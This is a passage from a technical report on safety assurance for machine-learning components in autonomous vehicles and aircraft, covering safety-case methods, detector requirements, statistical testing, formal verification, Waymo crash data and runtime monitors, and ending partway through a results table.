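The operating context consists of the ODD, the tasks the shuttle performs by itself, and the scenarios it may encounter. The division at S1 makes it harder to make the safety argument succeed by shrinking the ODD. If the developers remove heavy rain from the ODD, G1 becomes easier to prove, but G7 then has to cover a shuttle caught in heavy rain.

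Below G1, the developers must show that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario and that the design satisfies the safe operating concept, a set of requirements on the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Small black squares called assurance claim points mark places that need a further argument about confidence. One is on the list of hazards, because showing that the shuttle handles every listed hazard does little to establish its safety if the list is poor.

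The eight stages of SACE produce the material for this structure. In the kerb example, the developers would describe the bus stops on the route (stage 1), identify the scenario in which the shuttle mounts the pavement (stage 2), and set the one-metre rule (stage 3). They would divide that rule into requirements for cameras, mapping and steering (stage 4), choose a design that can meet them (stage 5), and look for dangers that the design introduces, such as low sun blinding a camera (stage 6). Stage 7 deals with operation outside the domain, and stage 8 with verification.

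In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. They describe a British consultation that offered the public three standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. A developer can therefore complete every stage of SACE and still face an objector who rejects the safety standard at the top of the argument.

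### Requirements for the stop-sign detector

For a learned component, SACE uses AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method by Paterson and colleagues. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of a safety case for the component.

The first stage sets safety requirements without mentioning machine learning. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues consider how fast the car may be travelling, how well it brakes on a bad road, and how many frames of video the car needs before it can respond. They arrive at three illustrative requirements:

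- SR1: The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- SR3: The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Even SR2 is less strict than it looks, because at 30 frames a second a rate of 1 per cent would produce a false sign detection about every three seconds. The rest of the car's software therefore has to ignore isolated detections. This will not help when an advertising board resembles a stop sign in many consecutive frames.

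The second stage translates these requirements into terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with the score of at least 0.90 described earlier, called mean average precision. To calculate it, a test program ranks the model's detections by confidence and counts each as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The program then plots precision, the share of detections that are correct, against recall, the share of signs found. The area under this curve is the average precision for one type of sign, and the score is the mean across all types.

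An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets any of the three requirements. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the stop signs, never finds the rest, and makes no false detections. Its average precision is 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Average precision also summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, while the car has to use one. A detector that gives every real sign a higher confidence than every false one would score a perfect 1, but if the car's threshold is low, the detector could still report a false sign in every frame and break SR2.

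SR3 has a similar problem. A box that is 10 per cent too wide and 10 per cent too tall still has an overlap of 0.83, a good match by the usual standards. If the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error nearly six times the limit. To justify the threshold, a proof must show that every breach of SR3 pushes the score below 0.90. Paterson and colleagues propose to show the converse, that an overlap poor enough to violate the score requirement also violates SR3.

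The obvious fix is to test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use. Paterson and colleagues partly do this later, when they compare candidate models on missed and false detections, so their process might well reveal the problem. They also list how to choose precise safety metrics for machine learning as an open question.

Even with separate tests, SR1 can be read in two ways. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could miss 4 signs in every 100 completely, find the others in 99 per cent of frames, and still pass with an average of 95.04 per cent. The car would then drive through 4 junctions in every 100. The same detector fails if SR1 applies to each sign. The two readings give such different results because misses come in runs. A branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next.

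### A more careful derivation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from an acceptable failure rate for a whole aircraft function and works down to a single image. The example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are also looking for the sign, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in a thousand flight hours. An earlier safety assessment limited the probability of missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, giving a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000, for a taxi operation with a sign present.

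The system examines 12 images during the approach and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least *x* of them. Let *n* be the number of images and *p* the probability of missing the sign in any one image. Confirmation fails when there are at least *y* = *n* − *x* + 1 misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = the sum, from *i* = *y* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

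where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from *n*. Pai sets *x* at 6, so 7 misses cause a failure. With *p* at 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, and the limit is reached when *p* is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the model to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images, which means a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

This 0.9 resembles the stop-sign score but is much better justified. Anyone who changes the number of images or the confirmation rule can recalculate it. Pai's formula also reveals a mistake in an earlier analysis of the same system, which allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections. By the formula, that combination fails about 4 times in 10,000, twice the limit.

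The weak point of the argument is its assumption that misses on the 12 images are independent. The images show the same sign from nearly the same place, in the same light. In the worst case, the model misses either all 12 or none, so a miss rate of 0.1 per image becomes a failure rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but says the formula serves only to set requirements, and that developers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences against both the overall limit and the rate per image. This reply works if developers do test the overall limit. Pai also maintains that the requirements meet the limit by construction, but for the rate per image that is true only if the images are independent, so the rate is best understood as a design target. The derivation also leaves out false alarms and objects that resemble the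 sign, and Pai concedes that omitting per-image false alarms and misclassifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Requirements for data

The third stage of AMLAS covers the data, which must have four properties. The table gives the requirements for the stop-sign detector and the responses Paterson and colleagues describe.

| Property | Requirement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resemble what the system will meet | Images represent those from the car's camera and show only signs used on UK roads | Accept a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance; remove foreign signs |
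| Completeness: the data cover the conditions that matter | Samples exist for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare and the other listed features | Add synthetic images because there are too few with heavy rain |
| Accuracy: the labels and measurements are right | Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
| Balance: each type has enough examples | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one type and discard surplus speed-limit signs |

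Some of these responses need their own arguments. Synthetic rain fills the gap only if it affects the network as real rain does. Merging the wildlife signs achieves balance by changing the list of signs. That is harmless for a car that only has to stop at stop signs, but a car that must respond differently to deer and ducks would need the original sign types.

Equal numbers of each sign help a model learn the rare ones, but they also make the data less realistic because they do not match the frequencies on the road. An average over balanced data therefore does not estimate how often the car will fail in service. Pai's derivation depends on test data that represent actual use, so a team needs at least two kinds of test set, one that resembles ordinary driving and one that concentrates on difficult cases.

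To check completeness, the team has to know which part of the ODD each image represents. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes five steps. Engineers first describe the ODD in ordinary language, then divide it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and then define a formal set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's own motion, the motion of others, and the surroundings, and rules exclude impossible combinations. Next, the engineers compare an existing data set with those dimensions. Finally, they remove irrelevant data and collect what is missing.

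The central tool is a mapping from each scenario to the data that illustrate it. A team can use it to check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution over scenarios is unbiased. For the shuttle, the scenario "pulls in at a stop, person waiting, snow on the kerb" might map to no images, so the team would know what to record next winter. The team can also work backwards from the data: if an image matches no scenario, either the image is irrelevant or the ODD is missing something.

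Rabe's doctoral proposal has still to be tested on established driving data sets, so it has not yet been shown that the method can make data sets smaller without loss of performance. Images that match no scenario are among the few clues to a condition the engineers forgot, so I think somebody should look at them before they are deleted.

### Training, verification and deployment

In the fourth stage of AMLAS, the team trains many candidate models and records the reasons for each decision. Paterson and colleagues consider starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because trucks and cars drive on similar roads. If several candidates meet the requirements, the team has to choose between fewer missed signs and fewer false detections.

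The fifth stage uses verification data that the developers have not seen, collected by people who deliberately look for difficult cases. For the illustrative detector, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the test's scale. The team can claim robustness only if fog in the domain stays below that level, so they may have to return to the data or the ODD.

In the sixth stage, the team puts the model into the car. In the example, the car's small computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the model's numbers less precisely. This can reduce performance, so the team repeats the verification on the actual hardware and checks SR1, SR2 and SR3 again.

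Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a pedestrian braking system and, in a study led by one of the method's authors, a wildfire alert. These cases show that engineers can use the method in quite different fields. The studies do not compare the resulting systems with ones developed without AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method works.

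ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, sets out similar work for road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, select suitable designs, manage data through its own life cycle, verify and validate the result, and plan for monitoring in use. They bring the evidence together in an assurance argument. The document builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, so car makers can add AI to processes they already follow. Rabe finds that those two standards give no explicit support for managing data sets, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. AMLAS, by contrast, provides ready-made argument patterns that can be used outside the car industry.

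### Criticism of safety cases

The best-known objection to safety arguments is that they encourage confirmation bias. Leveson argued in 2011 that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 strongly supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for some 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. They left about 40 per cent of the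 hazards open.

The same thing could happen with SACE and AMLAS, which together list 49 activities, most of them producing documents. A hurried team can fill in every box of an argument pattern without thinking hard about any of them. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that inappropriate reuse of arguments can be dangerous. Their translation of SR1 to SR3 into one score shows how this might happen, since the pattern has a place for a justification and an expert's approval would fill it.

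A neat diagram can also make readers more confident in an argument than the evidence justifies. Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an argument, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that the proposed techniques can give implausible results, and a figure of 98 per cent for the top claim may rest on a guess lower in the argument.

Defenders reply that these are faults of bad safety cases, and that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. One remedy is to have independent reviewers check the design, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend. For high-risk systems, they say, these reviewers may need to come from another organisation. Appointing an outsider is not enough, though. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the outside adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had failed to check the work properly.

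A stronger remedy is to put the counter-arguments into the case. The 2021 version of the GSN standard includes a notation for challenging a claim. A reviewer could challenge the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies SR1 by citing the detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and never finds the rest. The developers would then have to change the requirement, produce better evidence or withdraw the claim. This comes close to what Leveson asks for, provided the reviewers have the time and expertise to find serious objections and the authority to delay a release until somebody answers them.

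## Testing a system across its domain

A reviewer who doubts that the stop-sign detector works throughout its domain will ask which conditions the developers tested and how many times they tested each one. The number of tests needed grows very quickly as conditions are added, so much of the skill in testing is choosing where a limited number of tests will be most useful.

### Covering the combinations

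Paterson and colleagues describe their detector's conditions using six features, three with four grades and three with three grades, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Testing each combination once takes 1,728 tests, or somewhat fewer if some combinations cannot occur.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of grades because they expect most faults to need only one or two conditions to trigger them. There are 183 such pairs here, and each test covers 15 of them. Any two features with four grades each have 16 pairs, and a test can include only one of those, so the testers need at least 16 tests. Covering pairs takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, but it could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests.

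Pairwise testing suits ordinary software, in which a fault usually appears whenever its conditions arise. A trained detector may find one sign in fog and glare and then miss the next, even when both conditions are graded the same. One pass in each combination is therefore weak evidence, and testers have to repeat each test.

### How many trials are enough

If a detector fails in a share *p* of trials, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the testers want 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time in one combination. They need enough trials that a detector with a failure rate of 5 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

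0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

That means 59 trials without a failure for each combination, or about 102,000 for all 1,728. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the total rises to about 5.2 million.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each combination separately. If the detector failed 5 per cent of the time in every combination, about 84 combinations would still pass by chance. To be 95 per cent confident about every combination at once, the testers would need 204 trials in each, or about 350,000 in total. Even a detector that fails in only 1 per cent of trials has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59, and so of not passing a given combination. Testers can allow one failure and keep the same confidence, but then they need 93 trials per combination.

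These figures hold only if the trials are independent, but misses on video frames come in runs. At 30 frames a second, 59 frames are only about two seconds of the same sign in the same light. A standard formula converts *m* related frames into an equivalent number of independent ones, *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the results for any two frames. With 60 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the clip counts as about two independent trials. The testers therefore need 59 different signs, chosen at random from the places where the car will drive and preferably filmed on different days. Similarly, a coding agent that succeeds 59 times on one ticket has shown that it can handle that ticket, but not that it can handle other tickets of that kind.

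### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

To estimate how often a detector will fail on the road, testers multiply its failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs there and add up the results. Equal numbers of tests in every combination do not give this estimate on their own. The detector in the first section missed 15 of 20 signs in fog and none of 980 in clear air, an overall failure rate of 1.5 per cent. If one real sign in ten is in fog, the expected rate is 0.1 × 75 per cent + 0.9 × 0 per cent, or 7.5 per cent. Testers also have to allow for the small number of foggy images. Missing 15 of 20 signs is compatible with a failure rate in fog of 51 to 91 per cent, so the overall rate on the road could be between about 5 and 9 per cent.

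Weights for thousands of combinations are hard to find, because weather services publish how often it snows but not how often it snows on a tight curve beside a station. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a way to estimate them, using automated trains as the example. The modeller draws a tree of everything that can appear in the domain, including weather, track, signals and crossing roads, and divides each attribute into a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. The modeller then enters how often each class occurs, regardless of everything else, and lists the dependencies. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are rough curves, such as temperature rising towards midday, with a number for how closely the attribute follows the curve.

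A program then works out how often the classes occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that it snows 5 per cent of the time and is cold 30 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, there would be warm snow 3.5 per cent of the time. The rule reduces this to zero. With the totals unchanged, it must then be cold with snow 5 per cent of the time, cold without snow 25 per cent, and warm without snow 70 per cent.

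A curve usually leaves many possibilities. The program chooses the one that stays closest to the curve on average, by minimising

the sum over all *T* and *t* of *P*(*T*, *t*) × |*T* − *F*(*t*)|

while keeping the totals for each attribute fixed. *P*(*T*, *t*) is the probability of temperature *T* at time *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the temperature on the curve at that time. If the modeller has asked for a looser fit, the program shifts some probability to neighbouring classes and rescales until the totals are right again. It works down the tree in this way and produces a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities for each attribute depend on the attributes above it. Testers can draw random situations from the network and turn them into scenes for a simulator. A "fast" train, for instance, might get a speed of 87 km/h, drawn from a range of 50 to 150.

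Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of situations to test:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the lower rate that the developers expect. The values of *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how often the testers are willing to reject a good system or accept a bad one, and both are 1.645 if the limit for each error is 5 per cent. With *p*₀ at 1 per cent and *p* at 0.5 per cent, the formula gives about 3,130 trials, and the system passes if it fails no more than about 22 of them. A test that permitted no failures would need only 299 trials, but a system as good as the developers expect would fail it 78 per cent of the time.

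There is still little evidence for the method. A German research project used a rudimentary model to generate scenes for testing an object detector on trains, and Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) proposed the same kind of model two years earlier, but it has not yet had an in-depth trial on an AI system. The railway model also leaves out obvious dependencies, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing. Ideally, the classes would be fine enough that the detector was equally likely to fail in any situation within a class, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically.

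Testers would need a separate set of difficult cases even if the model were perfect. If one sign in 10,000 is half-hidden in heavy fog, a representative sample of 3,130 signs will probably contain none.

### Simulation, track and road

Most of the difficult cases have to come from simulation, where the developers of the driverless shuttle can repeat the approach to a snow-covered kerb thousands of times, with different depths of snow and positions of the sun, without endangering anyone. On a test track, they can run the real shuttle towards a dummy at a mock bus stop. They will manage far fewer runs, but the tyres, brakes and cameras are real. Driving on the actual route is the best way to discover what the developers forgot, such as the refuse lorries, and to measure how often each condition occurs. It is a poor way to study rare dangers, because the shuttle will meet few of them and each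 one may injure someone.

Engineers can also use each of the three kinds of test to check the others. If the shuttle brakes oddly on the road, they can recreate the situation in the simulator and vary it. If the simulated shuttle mounts the kerb, they can try the same approach on the track to see whether the real shuttle does too.

Simulation can also use crashes that have already happened. The *Safety Impact* page of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes a study of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Researchers reconstructed the crashes and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal crashes that only a machine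 would cause, because every crash in the sample was between human drivers.

### Searching for failures

Testers can have a program, called an optimiser, search for the most dangerous situations instead of drawing situations at random. They choose a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between the shuttle and a person, and the optimiser adjusts the scene to make that distance as small as possible. If the shuttle passes closer to the person when the sun is lower, the optimiser lowers the sun further and then varies something else. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues used a related method, adaptive stress testing, on a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Their program looked for the most probable sequences of events that ended in a near collision, so that engineers would not spend time on very unlikely ones.

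A search that finds 40 failures shows that the system can fail, but the count does not measure how often it will, because the search was directed towards failures. A search that finds none is also hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the optimiser may have been stuck in a part of the domain without failures.

Importance sampling turns a deliberately biased set of tests into an estimate of the real failure rate. The testers draw dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reduce the weight of each result to compensate:

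estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × the sum over *i* of *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *N* simulated situations, and *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The situation has probability *p*(*x*ᵢ) in reality and *q*(*x*ᵢ) in the test.

Suppose a person steps out in thick fog on one trip in 10,000, and the shuttle fails in one in five of those cases but never otherwise. The true rate is one failure in 50,000 trips, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would almost certainly find none. If the testers put the person and the fog into half of the 1,000 runs, they should see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 10 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need more than five million runs to match that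 precision.

However, the estimate depends on *p*. If people step out in thick fog on one trip in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The method is also unreliable if testers seldom or never sample the situations in which the system fails, because they may then report a low failure rate with a misleadingly small margin of error.

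### Evidence that a simulator is credible

A simulated failure rate is useful only if the system behaves in the simulator as it does in the real world. Developers can check this by running the same situations in the simulator and in the real world and comparing the results, first for individual behaviors, such as a vehicle's braking distance on wet asphalt, and then for the whole vehicle.

A simulator can match the real failure rate without reproducing the real failures. In 200 track runs towards a stop sign, each with a simulated copy, a detector might miss 20 signs on the track and 20 in the simulator. If only five of the misses occur in the same runs, the simulator predicts individual failures little better than chance, which would produce about two matches. Its average would be right for this set of runs but could be badly wrong for another, and engineers who used it to fix the detector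 would mostly fix failures that do not happen in reality.

The comparison also validates the simulator only for the conditions it included. A simulator that matches the track in light rain may be wrong in heavy rain, when drops on the lens begin to affect the image. Severe crashes are the hardest case because developers need simulation most for them and have the fewest real examples for comparison. Developers can partly make up for this by checking the components separately. For example, they can film real signs through a spray of water and test whether the detector misses the same ones in simulated rain.

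### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input in a region rather than just a sample of them. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X designed for drones. Researchers had compressed its advice tables into 45 small neural networks, much as Werner and colleagues later did in pyCASX. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks.

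Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and passes on the total; otherwise it is off and passes on zero. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations. There are 2^300 possible patterns, far too many to check one by one, but limits on the inputs eliminate most of them. Suppose a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its total is between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is always on, and the program can ignore every pattern in which it is off. If a unit could be either on or off, the program tries both. Eventually it either finds an input that violates the statement or proves that there is none.

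One of the statements concerns an aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Katz and colleagues proved that, for 42 of the networks, no input in this region produces the advice that the drone is clear of conflict. Testing could not establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. They also found an input that violated another statement.

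The proof covers only one piece of advice, but whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft respond. The proof assumes that the numbers entering the network are correct, so engineers have to widen the region to allow for sensor error. Most programs that produce such proofs also treat arithmetic as exact, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds its results.

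Cameras pose a more basic problem, because nobody can write down the numerical limits of "all images of a stop sign in fog". A typical proof about an image network therefore starts from a single photograph and shows that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof does not extend to other photographs, and neither does Paterson and colleagues' guarantee about fog.

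Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so with known methods the computation can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. Newer programs have proved statements about image networks with more than 100 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to individual images. The size of the input region therefore limits these proofs as much as the size of the network does. Small networks with a few physical inputs, like those in pyCASX, are the most promising candidates.

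### How many miles without a death

For a whole vehicle on public roads, the most persuasive evidence would seem to be a long record without serious accidents. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how long it would have to be. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the failure rate per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)^*n*. This is the same calculation as for the 59 trials, with miles instead of images:

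*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the developers could claim only that the cars are probably no worse than the average human driver. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers.

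Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before selling the cars. Testing for injuries takes fewer miles than testing for deaths, because injuries are much more common. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not establish that the taxis' fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. The calculation uses an average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for all American roads and all kinds of vehicle, including motorcycles, and assumes that the system does not change over the miles driven. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically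 significant comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to compare their injury crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

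The company produced these figures about its own product. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a partly independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They read the official reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The two analyses reach almost the same percentage, although the rates used to calculate it are very different.

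| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo crashes counted | All reported crashes with an alleged injury | Only those a person would probably have reported to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police records, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives and raised to allow for unreported injuries | Police records for the whole urban area, unadjusted |
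| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82 per cent | 81 per cent |

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis work, and crashes are more common there. Both adjustments are reasonable, but each makes Waymo look better. Waymo would still have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes in a deliberately harsh comparison between its own rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police, and the unadjusted human rate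 of 1.49.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's taxis make the present roads safer, but it does not show that they drive as well as a careful person. Waymo uses a model of an alert, sober driver in its simulations, but cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a slightly stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models, which tend to have better safety equipment.

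Both analyses leave out freeways, so neither supports any claim about them. The mix of other roads is harder to match. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more of its miles on slow streets, that could explain part of the difference in injuries, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit to work out how much. Time of day seems to bias the comparison against Waymo instead. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study of 127 million miles, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the taxis drive more at night and in crowded areas, when and where people crash more. After they allowed for this, the reduction in injury crashes was again 82 per cent.

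Teoh and colleagues analysed 64 crashed Waymo cars, 31 of which had nobody inside to injure. This explains some of the fall in injuries, but not most of it. Waymo also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is on board.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Those rules changed in June 2025, partway through the period (Waymo 2025, release notes). The change mainly affects reports of minor damage, since companies still have to report any crash with an alleged injury. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies it voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues had to rely on it too. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because no other company publishes enough mileage data.

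Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, and the 82 per cent figure combines all the versions, so it does not describe the current version alone. Recent versions count for more because the fleet now drives millions of miles a week, but the average could still obscure the effect of a dangerous update for some time. At the current injury rate, the company would need about 12 million miles with a new version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. Detecting a doubling in the rate of deaths would take far longer.

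## Recognising the edge of the domain and leaving it safely

Test results apply only in the conditions that the tests covered, and a system can leave those conditions in the middle of a journey. For example, fog may form after a driverless shuttle has left the station. The shuttle then has to detect the fog and respond safely, and it can fail at either step.

### What a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort runtime monitors by what they look at:

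- An ODD monitor checks whether the declared conditions hold, for example whether an aircraft is within the permitted range of positions.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks at the model's output, or at numbers inside the model, for signs that this particular answer is wrong.

These checks can give conflicting results. A model may correctly process an image unlike any it was trained on but fail on an ordinary one. A correct output can also lead to a dangerous command, so engineers need a separate check on what the vehicle does next.

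Dario and colleagues compared the monitors on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. They started with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and removed the 36 per cent that were outside the ODD they had adopted. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 of the rest, which showed 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that was not there.

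The ODD monitor compares six numbers with fixed ranges. For instance, the aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, but the data set has no record of the weather, so the monitor would pass an aircraft in thick fog if the six numbers were in range.

### How the detectors decide

The study's out-of-distribution monitor uses four properties of an image: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. It works in four steps:

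1. Calculate the four properties for every training image.
2. Fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, such as 1 per cent.
4. Reject any new image that has at least one property outside its limits.

This method looks at one property at a time and can therefore miss an odd combination. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how properties vary together. For two properties, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the squared distance is

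*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose that brighter images usually have more visible edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average on both properties has a *D*² of 4.4. An image two above on brightness and two below on edges has a *D*² of 40. If the values follow a normal distribution, 99 per cent of training images score below 9.2, so a detector with that threshold accepts the first image and rejects the second. Separate 1 per cent limits, at 2.58 standard deviations, would accept both.

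Engineers often apply the same calculation to numbers inside the network. Many papers call the result an out-of-distribution detector, but Dario and colleagues classify it as an out-of-model-scope monitor, because an odd value may come from the model's processing rather than from the image.

Their own out-of-model-scope monitor compares each new detection with correct detections from the training images. To build it, they ran the model on those images and saved the last set of numbers it calculated before each correct detection. They grouped similar sets and gave each group a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value of each number. The monitor rejects a new detection if its numbers lie outside every box. For example, with a single box from 2 to 5 on the first number and −1 to 1 on the second, it would accept (4, 0.5) and reject (4, 3).

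### How well they worked

The table gives the results on the 2,212 test images. The last column is the model's error rate on the images that the monitors let through, calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Error rate on accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
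| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
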